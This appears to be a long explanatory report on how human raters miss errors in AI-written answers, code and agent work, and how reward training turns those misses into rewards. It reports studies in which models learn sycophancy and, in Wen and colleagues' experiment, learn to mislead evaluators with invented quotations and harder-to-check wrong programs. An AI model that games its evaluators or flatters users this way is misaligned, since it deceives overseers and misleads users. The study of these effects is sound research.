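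In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task highlighted the exact passages they thought contained errors in computer-written text or propaganda techniques. The researchers reviewed 108 of the highlights and considered only 45.3% of them correct. This figure doesn't measure how many errors the crowdworkers missed, but it suggests that false alarms can be far more common than in Cecil and Freedman's study when raters have to mark exact passages.

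### What a factual error does to the overall score

A preference label records a rater's overall judgement, so it can reflect an error only if the rater notices the error and counts it in that judgement. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to mark the ten faults in 900 responses and another group to score the same responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The responses came from four language models of the time and from human-written reference texts.

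The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the scores from the faults. This method gives each fault a weight, the expected drop in score when the fault is present, and sets the weight to zero if the fault adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten faults had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the expected score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four faults were the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of responses, so the experiment can't show that raters are indifferent to them.

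Hosking and colleagues concluded that overall scores under-represent factual accuracy. Raters may care less about facts than about getting an answer, or the people who gave the scores may not have noticed the errors. The regression can't separate these explanations, especially because it relied on errors marked by the first group of raters, who probably missed many themselves. Responses with unnoticed errors were counted as error-free, which obscures the difference between accurate and inaccurate responses.

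Another result favours the second explanation. The raters who marked faults then gave an overall score, and their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every fault than the scores of raters who hadn't marked faults. People who had just looked for errors gave them more weight. A company could therefore ask raters to check for errors before they choose a response, though the checklist would also influence which faults they cared about.

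Raters' general impression of a response also influences how they judge its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed a response next to a prompt it didn't belong to, raters reported more factual errors in it. The mismatch couldn't make a true statement false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters apparently disliked the response and then assumed it was also factually wrong.

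A rater's overall impression of a response can be a poor guide to how many errors it contains. Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated whole responses on a three-point scale, and these ratings had a correlation of only −0.39 with the share of a response's sections that contained errors. (A perfect match would be close to −1, since more errors should mean a lower rating.) Among responses of three or more sections that every annotator had rated fully accurate, most contained at least one error, and several had errors in more than half their sections. For responses of one or two sections in which every section had an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

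### Confident and flattering answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters miss more errors when a response has a certain tone. They added hidden instructions to the prompts, telling the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The experiment covered 1,500 responses, about 300 in each style, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error.

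| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, even though the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious ones. For every 100 errors the researchers would have found, raters reported about 57 in cautious responses and 9 in authoritative ones. Complex language did not reduce the raters' error reports in this way. Raters also missed more inconsistencies with the request when responses were authoritative. They reported inconsistency in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of authoritative ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

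The researchers' own figures come from small samples. They checked 300 responses, about 60 in each of the five styles, and then left out refusals. The 24.6% for authoritative responses is therefore about 14 responses, and the 12.5% for cautious ones is about six, so the authoritative responses may not really have contained twice as many errors. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither the small samples nor these differences explain why raters reported fewer errors in the authoritative responses than in the cautious ones.

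Confident responses also got higher scores. A third group of raters judged how assertive the responses were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. It isn't clear whether assertiveness raised the scores, because better answers may well sound more confident. Even so, a rater who takes confidence as a sign of accuracy is making a systematic error.

An incorrect response can also win approval by telling people what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 misconceptions, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each misconception, raters saw a user state it and chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. Five raters judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in total. Raters were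 instructed not to check facts with outside sources.

Raters usually preferred the correction, so people without expert knowledge could often tell a good argument for a truth from a good argument for a falsehood. They did so less reliably when the misconception was harder, meaning that the model Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true.

The test was severe because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 responses for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the most appealing. Few chatbots would produce anything so persuasive by accident. But the test was also mild in one respect, because the raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions. Someone who holds the belief may be easier to persuade, and Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to give more reliable judgements.

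Some of the choices counted as mistakes may not have been mistakes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that a few of the misconceptions they used might be true. One in the hardest group, "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", is at least debatable.

The same researchers looked for this tendency in ordinary preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of whole responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response the rater chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points,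 so matching the user's beliefs was rarely enough on its own to determine the choice. The truthfulness estimate depends on GPT-4's comparisons, which could be wrong.

### Answers with references

Citations should make errors easier to catch by showing raters where to look, but they can also reassure raters who don't look. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared whole responses from models that could search the web. Responses with more citations that supported their claims were more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.29 in the researchers' statistical model. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, although raters could have seen the problem by opening the source.

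People who ask about research seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) analysed choices between whole responses to questions about scientific literature, and its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which also used whole responses to research questions, people preferred responses with fewer but more diverse citations and penalised those whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

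A rater can catch a mismatch with the reference list without opening any sources. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work or more knowledge. SciArena's users presumably did that work or already knew the papers, but a rater with a few minutes per task and no background in the subject is more likely to behave like Search Arena's users.

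## How often unaided raters miss errors in code and reasoning

In three studies from 2026, people missed about half of the errors in code, even though code should be easier to check than medical advice because raters can run it. People did much better on short pieces of reasoning that they could check against explicit rules.

### Inserted bugs in short programs

McAleese and colleagues gave their reviewers good conditions. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They wrote critiques of programs containing inserted bugs, and could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because the request wasn't in English or the task was broken. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. The programs were also short, with altered answers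 in the study's training data averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few dozen lines of code.

The contractors still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than language models did, even though OpenAI had asked for bugs that a model sometimes missed. The paper plots the contractors' catch rate without giving the number.

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques to find out why they did worse, and named three causes in order of importance. The first was that contractors wrote shorter reviews, and a critique that makes fewer claims is less likely to mention any particular bug. The study counted only what contractors wrote down, so someone who reported one serious problem and then stopped would have missed the inserted bug if it was a different one. Contractors may therefore have found some of the missed bugs if they had kept looking.

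The second cause was missing domain knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. A program by ChatGPT that appears in the paper has a flaw that takes such knowledge to spot. The program should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`, so it checks whether the file's path starts with that text. A similarly named directory passes the same check:

```python
"/safedir-old/passwords.txt".startswith("/safedir")   # True
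```

The check accepts every path it should, so a rater who tries a few ordinary files will see nothing wrong. Someone who has worked on security would know to try a path like this one, but a programmer could do other Python work for five years without ever needing to.

The third cause was that some of the bugs were hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models of the time, but they considered these contractors representative of the people who produced ChatGPT's training data.

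### Choosing between two programs

Raters who write preference labels only have to pick the better response; they don't have to describe a bug. McAleese and colleagues tested this with the pairs of passing and failing programs mentioned earlier, written for contest problems. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to pick the program that passed, and they couldn't run the code.

Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the researchers were able to collect pairs on which contractors struggled to tell the two programs apart. Accuracy on a two-way choice also makes raters look better than their catch rate would. If a rater spots the deciding flaw in a share c of pairs and guesses on the rest,

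`accuracy = c + (1 − c) / 2`

so a rater who is right 75% of the time may have found the flaw in only half of the pairs, and one who is right 60% of the time in only a fifth.

Contest problems are harder than most requests to a chatbot. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, used everyday questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, compared two answers to each question, one written by a person and the other by the free version of ChatGPT. They could run code and search the web, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and completed about five questions.

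In a study by Kabir and colleagues, 12 participants failed to recognise ChatGPT's incorrect answers 39% of the time. Asked why, seven said that its thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. However, the study found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers about it, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a real one.

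Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. They therefore preferred an incorrect answer in about 27% of all comparisons, assuming the human answers were correct. This rate is specific to the experiment, because the researchers picked eight questions and ChatGPT answered five of them incorrectly.

### Judging a single assertion

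Programmers can miss mistakes even in very short pieces of code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a statement, usually a line or two long, that stops a program with an error if some condition is false. Each assertion in the study tested the output of a short function, and participants had to decide whether it was correct, meaning that it would accept every right output. They spent a little over two minutes on each.

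They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. So they missed 51% of the errors and raised false alarms on 26% of the correct assertions. To see how little information these judgements contained, suppose that participants worked out the answer for a share k of assertions and guessed on the rest, guessing "correct" with probability g:

`accuracy on correct assertions = k + (1 − k)g`

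`accuracy on incorrect assertions = k + (1 − k)(1 − g)`

The two figures add up to 1 + k. The measured figures add up to 1.23, so k is 0.23. Participants therefore did as well as people who knew the answer 23% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, choosing "correct" in about two out of three guesses.

One of the functions returns a sorted list of the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion about it realised that it was wrong:

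```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Suppose `l1` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `l2` is `[1, 4]`. The function should return `[1]`, and `ret` holds that output. The assertion keeps both 1s from `l1`, so it compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and rejects a correct answer. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts values in `ret`, where 1 appears only once, so it doesn't remove the repeated 1, though it looks as if it would. As with `[[]] * n`, the code looks enough like a correct solution that a reader may not work through it.

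Participants did much better on a correct assertion about the same function, which 92% recognised. The pattern was reversed for another function, `match_parens`, where 82% identified the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. An average false-alarm rate of 26% can therefore include items that most participants get wrong.

Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a company couldn't have used it to decide which judgements to check again. Programming experience and knowledge of Python didn't predict accuracy either. Most of the assertions came with a model-written comment explaining what they did, so these raters weren't entirely unaided. But without one, participants were right 63% of the time, close to their overall average.

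### Checking the work of agents

Programmers increasingly give a whole task to an agent, a system that edits files and runs commands by itself, and then review the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six Python functions. Two of the six contained a "silent defect", a bug that the automatic checks supplied with the task didn't detect. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions, including whether its code was correct.

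Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They noticed another four without managing to fix them, so the catch rate was about 45%. The researchers traced what happened to each defect:

| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
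| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task, but only 8% in the hardest one. As with response A, being able to run the code helped only those who thought of the right test.

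Knowing more Python seems to have helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of their defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced ones fixed 57%. Participants were hardly aware of what they had missed. In 79% of the cases where they left a defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants recognised a defect more often when they tested for it, but they were no more likely than before to go beyond the supplied checks. The study had no comparison group that worked without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the interface.

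People also trust the supplied checks outside experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers have difficulty reviewing code written by agents, and that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

People also miss errors when an agent's task is to look something up. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were right. Participants had the agent's action log, its screenshots and their own browser, and they took just under four minutes per answer. In the baseline condition, without the researchers' new checking tools, they judged 73% of the answers correctly. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected only two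 of 24 right ones.

Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, so the saving could be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate.

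These tasks are small compared with much of what agents now do. Participants in the coding study reviewed one function at a time, which the researchers note doesn't reflect the scale of real software development. The catch rate on single functions may not apply to changes that span many files, because those have more places for bugs but also give the reviewer more tests and documentation.

### Where people catch nearly everything

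People can be very good at finding errors in reasoning when the response is short and the standard is clear. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) designed three such tasks for *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. In one, a model had to write and solve a maths problem that met certain requirements, such as using only whole numbers. In another, it had to say whether a passage supported each part of a claim, and in the third, whether a factual question had an answer or rested on a mistake. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students trained on practice examples, then annotated 900 responses, taking about six minutes for each.

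To measure how well people could do this, the researchers had annotators judge 35 responses for each of the three tasks and two models, 210 in all. They scored an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines recall, which here is the share of faulty responses that an annotator marked as faulty, with precision, the share of marked responses that really were faulty:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

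On GPT-4's maths problems, annotators caught 81.8% of the faulty responses and raised no false alarms, which gives an F1 of 90% (2 × 1 × 0.818 / 1.818).

The score of 95.7 is high partly because most of the responses were faulty. If the 210 had the same proportion of faulty responses as the full set, marking every response as faulty would have scored about 83. Recall, which is easier to interpret, averaged 93%, so annotators missed about 7% of faulty responses. They missed 12% of those from GPT-4 but only 1% of those from Llama 2, a weaker model, which suggests that errors get harder to spot as models improve. The correct labels also came from the same group of annotators, so the test couldn't detect mistakes they all tended to make.

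Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave raters an even simpler task in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. A model solved puzzles, such as sorting a list of words, in numbered steps, and people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step. At least three people judged each solution. Their agreement on four kinds of puzzle ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

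Raters could also agree often because they share a blind spot, but that is less likely here because they can check each step against the earlier ones without outside knowledge. In one solution, the model was sorting "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", and its fourth step left out "hypochlorite". Anyone can see the omission by comparing that step with the list.

The final answer to that puzzle was still right, because the model put the missing word back in the last step. Correct answers with mistakes in the reasoning were common in another type of puzzle, logical deduction. The researchers had included 45 logical deduction solutions with correct final answers, and at least 39 of them contained a mistake. A rater who checked only the final answers would have missed all of these mistakes.

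### What goes with a high or low miss rate

| Study | Task | People | Time per item | Tools | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Find an inserted bug | Contractors, median five years of Python | About 50 minutes | Running code, manuals | Far more than models missed |
| McAleese and colleagues | Pick the contest program that passes | Same pool | Up to 20 minutes | Could not run code | Accuracy fell with difficulty |
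| Kabir and colleagues | Judge answers to coding questions | 12 programmers, mostly students | About 4 minutes per pair | Running code, web search | 39% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Judge one assertion | 86 programmers | About 2 minutes | Not reported | 51% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Review an agent's function | 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers | 6 minutes if missed, 11 if fixed | Running code, questions to the agent | 55% |
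| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge a web agent's answer | 12 technology employees | About 4 minutes | Browser, record of the agent's actions | 46% |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Judge a short response against set criteria | Trained faculty and graduate students | About 6 minutes | Not reported | 7% |
| Tyen and colleagues | Find the first wrong step | Non-experts with guidelines | Not reported | Not reported | Not measured, but near-perfect agreement |

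Time alone doesn't explain the differences, since contractors with fifty minutes did poorly and annotators with six did well. Within a study, people who caught errors tended to take longer. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on those they accepted. The gap was wider in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but the longer time there includes fixing the bug. Neither result shows that telling people to slow down would help, because someone who suspects an error will spend longer investigating it.

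Expertise was associated with better results when people reviewed an agent's functions, but made no detectable difference when they reviewed assertions or answers to coding questions. Years of experience may be the wrong measure if, as McAleese and colleagues found, contractors often lack knowledge of a particular library.

The tasks differ most clearly in how much of the check the rater has to devise. Tyen and colleagues' annotators could compare each step with the previous ones, and Kamoi and colleagues' had criteria to apply. The people reviewing agents also had written requirements, but they had to come up with an input that would show whether the code met them. Kaufman and Murali saw a similar pattern when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Participants generally did well on assertions they could compare with the function's description one condition at a time, and could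 then identify specific faults, such as a missing check for whole numbers. When they used intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

This comparison across studies can't establish a cause, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Kamoi and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that people could judge reliably.

Errors were common in all of these experiments, which may have kept raters alert. In most of them, at least half of the items were faulty, and 85% of the solutions in Tyen and colleagues' study had a wrong final answer. Code reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare, as the students who sorted blood cells did. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some of the agent's functions failed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one of these obvious failures, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between.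 The second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a rater who has just read a run of good responses will miss more bugs than raters did in most of these experiments.

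## What reward training does with missed errors

A reward model learns from thousands of preference labels, so random errors in the labels largely cancel out and it can still learn which responses are better. But if raters mostly miss errors in one kind of response, such as assertive ones, the reward model can learn to prefer that kind even when those responses are wrong.

### How labels become rewards

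Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For the two Python responses in the first section, the chance that a rater prefers response B is

`P = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of B − reward of A))`

If the rewards are equal, P is 0.50. If response B's reward is higher by 1, P is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2.2, P is 0.90. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

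Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 90 of 100 raters choose response B, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

The formula doesn't account for whether a response is correct. If 56 of 100 raters choose response A because they miss its bug, response A gets the higher reward.

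### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose each label comes out reversed with probability ε, whatever the responses. If careful raters would prefer response B with probability P, the recorded labels favour it with probability

`(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P`

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same formula, but let ε differ from pair to pair. With a fixed ε, it gives:

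| Preference of careful raters | With 10% flipped | With 25% flipped | With 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better response is still preferred more often than not, but the signal is weaker. When a quarter of labels are wrong, a preference of 0.90 shrinks to 0.70, and the difference in reward falls from 2.2 to 0.85. A preference of 0.60 shrinks to 0.55, half as far from an even split, so a company would need about four times as many labels to be equally sure which response is better.

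### Experiments with flipped labels

Even the person who gave a label may not notice that it has changed. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. The participants noticed only 9% of these swaps.

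Researchers test how wrong labels affect training by reversing a known share of the labels, then testing the resulting reward model on pairs whose labels they didn't change. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept nearly all of their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. Accuracy here means how often the reward model ranks a pair in the same order as the original label.

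*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline in accuracy as more labels are replaced with arbitrary ones. On one benchmark, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them. These results make the model look more robust than it is, because an arbitrary label is right by luck about half the time, so replacing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

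Accuracy also understates the damage from wrong labels. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference data, after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average difference in reward between the better and worse response halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry calculation predicts this pattern, since random errors shrink the differences in reward before they change which response scores higher.

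Swapping labels also worsened the order in which reward models ranked responses, which matters when a company picks the highest-scoring response. Shrinkage alone would leave that order unchanged. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each damaged reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selections improved on a random pick, and with half of them swapped there was no improvement. The damaged models' own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a company that looked only at those scores would have thought that selection was working. The original labels were ordinary human labels, with whatever errors they contained, so this experiment measures only the harm from added errors.

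It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest differences in reward or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear cases left the signal largely intact, but swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Swapping the close ones flipped 40% of preferences in the smaller model, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Missed errors probably cluster in close pairs, because two responses look about equally good to a rater who notices nothing wrong with either. But Wu swapped every label in the chosen group, and real raters would get some of them right.

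Many researchers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself, treating a response's reward as how much more probable training has made it. Xu and colleagues tested DPO on a model with a billion parameters, flipping labels according to features of the pair, such as the length of the responses, instead of at random. On the UltraFeedback dataset, accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 59% with 20% of labels flipped and 52% with 40%. The decline was much steeper than *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found, which suggests that errors tied to particular kinds of pair do more harm than scattered ones. The comparison is rough, since the two papers trained different kinds of model.

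Accuracy was also a poor guide to how well the model wrote. Xu and colleagues had another language model compare the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. On UltraFeedback, the trained model's win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of labels flipped, but was 64% with 40% flipped, even though accuracy was then close to chance. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy only from 99% to 94% but lowered the win rate from 87% to 34%.

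### When raters lean towards the wrong answer

All the numbers in the next calculation are invented. A user asks a factual question and gets two answers, one correct and plainly worded, the other wrong but assertive. A rater catches the error with probability h and then prefers the correct answer. A rater who misses it prefers the assertive answer with probability a, because it sounds better. The correct answer wins with probability

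`h + (1 − h)(1 − a) = 1 − a + ha`

If a is 0.8, the result depends on the catch rate as follows:

| Catch rate (h) | Correct answer wins | Its reward, relative to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | +1.66 |

With a catch rate of 0.30, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, and collecting more labels makes this more likely. The wrong answer would win a majority about 87% of the time in a sample of 100 labels and more than 99.9% of the time in a sample of 1,000. With a catch rate of 0.50, the correct answer would get the higher reward, even though raters would still miss half of the errors.

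The break-even catch rate is 1 − 1/(2a), where a is how often raters who miss the error choose the assertive answer. If they choose it 60% of the time, a catch rate of 17% is enough. If they have no preference for it, any catch rate above zero is enough. The catch rate a company needs therefore depends on how appealing its model's mistakes are to raters who miss them. Catch rates as low as 10% are plausible, given how few errors Hosking and colleagues' raters reported in authoritative responses.

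The calculation optimistically assumes that every rater who catches the error will choose the correct answer. If one in ten of those raters preferred the assertive answer for its other merits, the correct answer's share at a catch rate of 0.50 would fall from 0.60 to 0.55.

A lead of 56 to 44 for the wrong answer may look harmless, but the last stage of training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of that stage, in which the trained model gives each response with a probability proportional to

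`starting probability × e^(β × reward)`

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the starting model gives the correct and the wrong answer equally often. With the rewards from a catch rate of 0.30, the trained model gives the wrong answer 77% of the time if β is 5 and 92% of the time if β is 10. With the rewards from a catch rate of 0.50 and a β of 10, it gives the correct answer 98% of the time.

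Shapira and colleagues proved that if raters tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief over ones that correct it, the reward model will too, provided that its formula can fit the raters' preferences. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more wouldn't solve the problem. The strength of the raters' preferences also matters. If raters slightly favour most agreeing responses but overwhelmingly reject a few blatant ones, the average reward for agreeing can still be lower than for correcting. Weak training then reduces agreement, but strong training depends mainly on the responses with the highest rewards, so it can increase agreement if the most convincing false answers are among them.

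To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment can't show why agreement was sometimes rewarded more. Raters may have missed the errors, or noticed them and liked the agreeable tone anyway.

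### What Wen and colleagues found

The calculation suggests that a model trained on feedback from raters who catch few errors should get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks.

The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. A model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

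Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses, and the task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated one. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the evaluators and the full set of tests (0.49).

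The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged the outputs that the model produced for 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version each output came from.

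| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, although approval rose in all three cases. The last row, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of errors missed, not the rate of false alarms. They calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later outputs weren't simply answers to harder questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

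Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. It was not due to less effort either, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The model's outputs were harder to judge after training. Before training, it often argued for both answers at once or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its incorrect programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so the students evaluating them relied more on testing. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but was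 laid out so clearly that an evaluator could easily find the mistake.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models when their outputs matched the answer key or passed the full set of tests. The models did improve at the tasks, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. This is good evidence that flaws in the original rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

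### How far the result extends

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study's code and found that the question-answering results came from unusual conditions. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, at most 482 tokens by Chandna and colleagues' reading of the code. When they had GPT-4o check these extracts, it rated 88.6% of those in the training set insufficient to answer the questions, which means that in most cases the model could only guess and make its guess sound good.

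Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. With the original settings, the reward also rose while accuracy slipped. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could process them, had it reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the passages cut again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but one of the other changes may have stopped the decline. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

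Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts long inputs. The first point has some merit, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But their own evaluators could at least search the passage, and before reward training they were right 57% to 59% of the time. A reward model without the passage has less information than the raters it stands in for, so its catch rate in the earlier calculation is close to zero, except where an argument contradicts itself.

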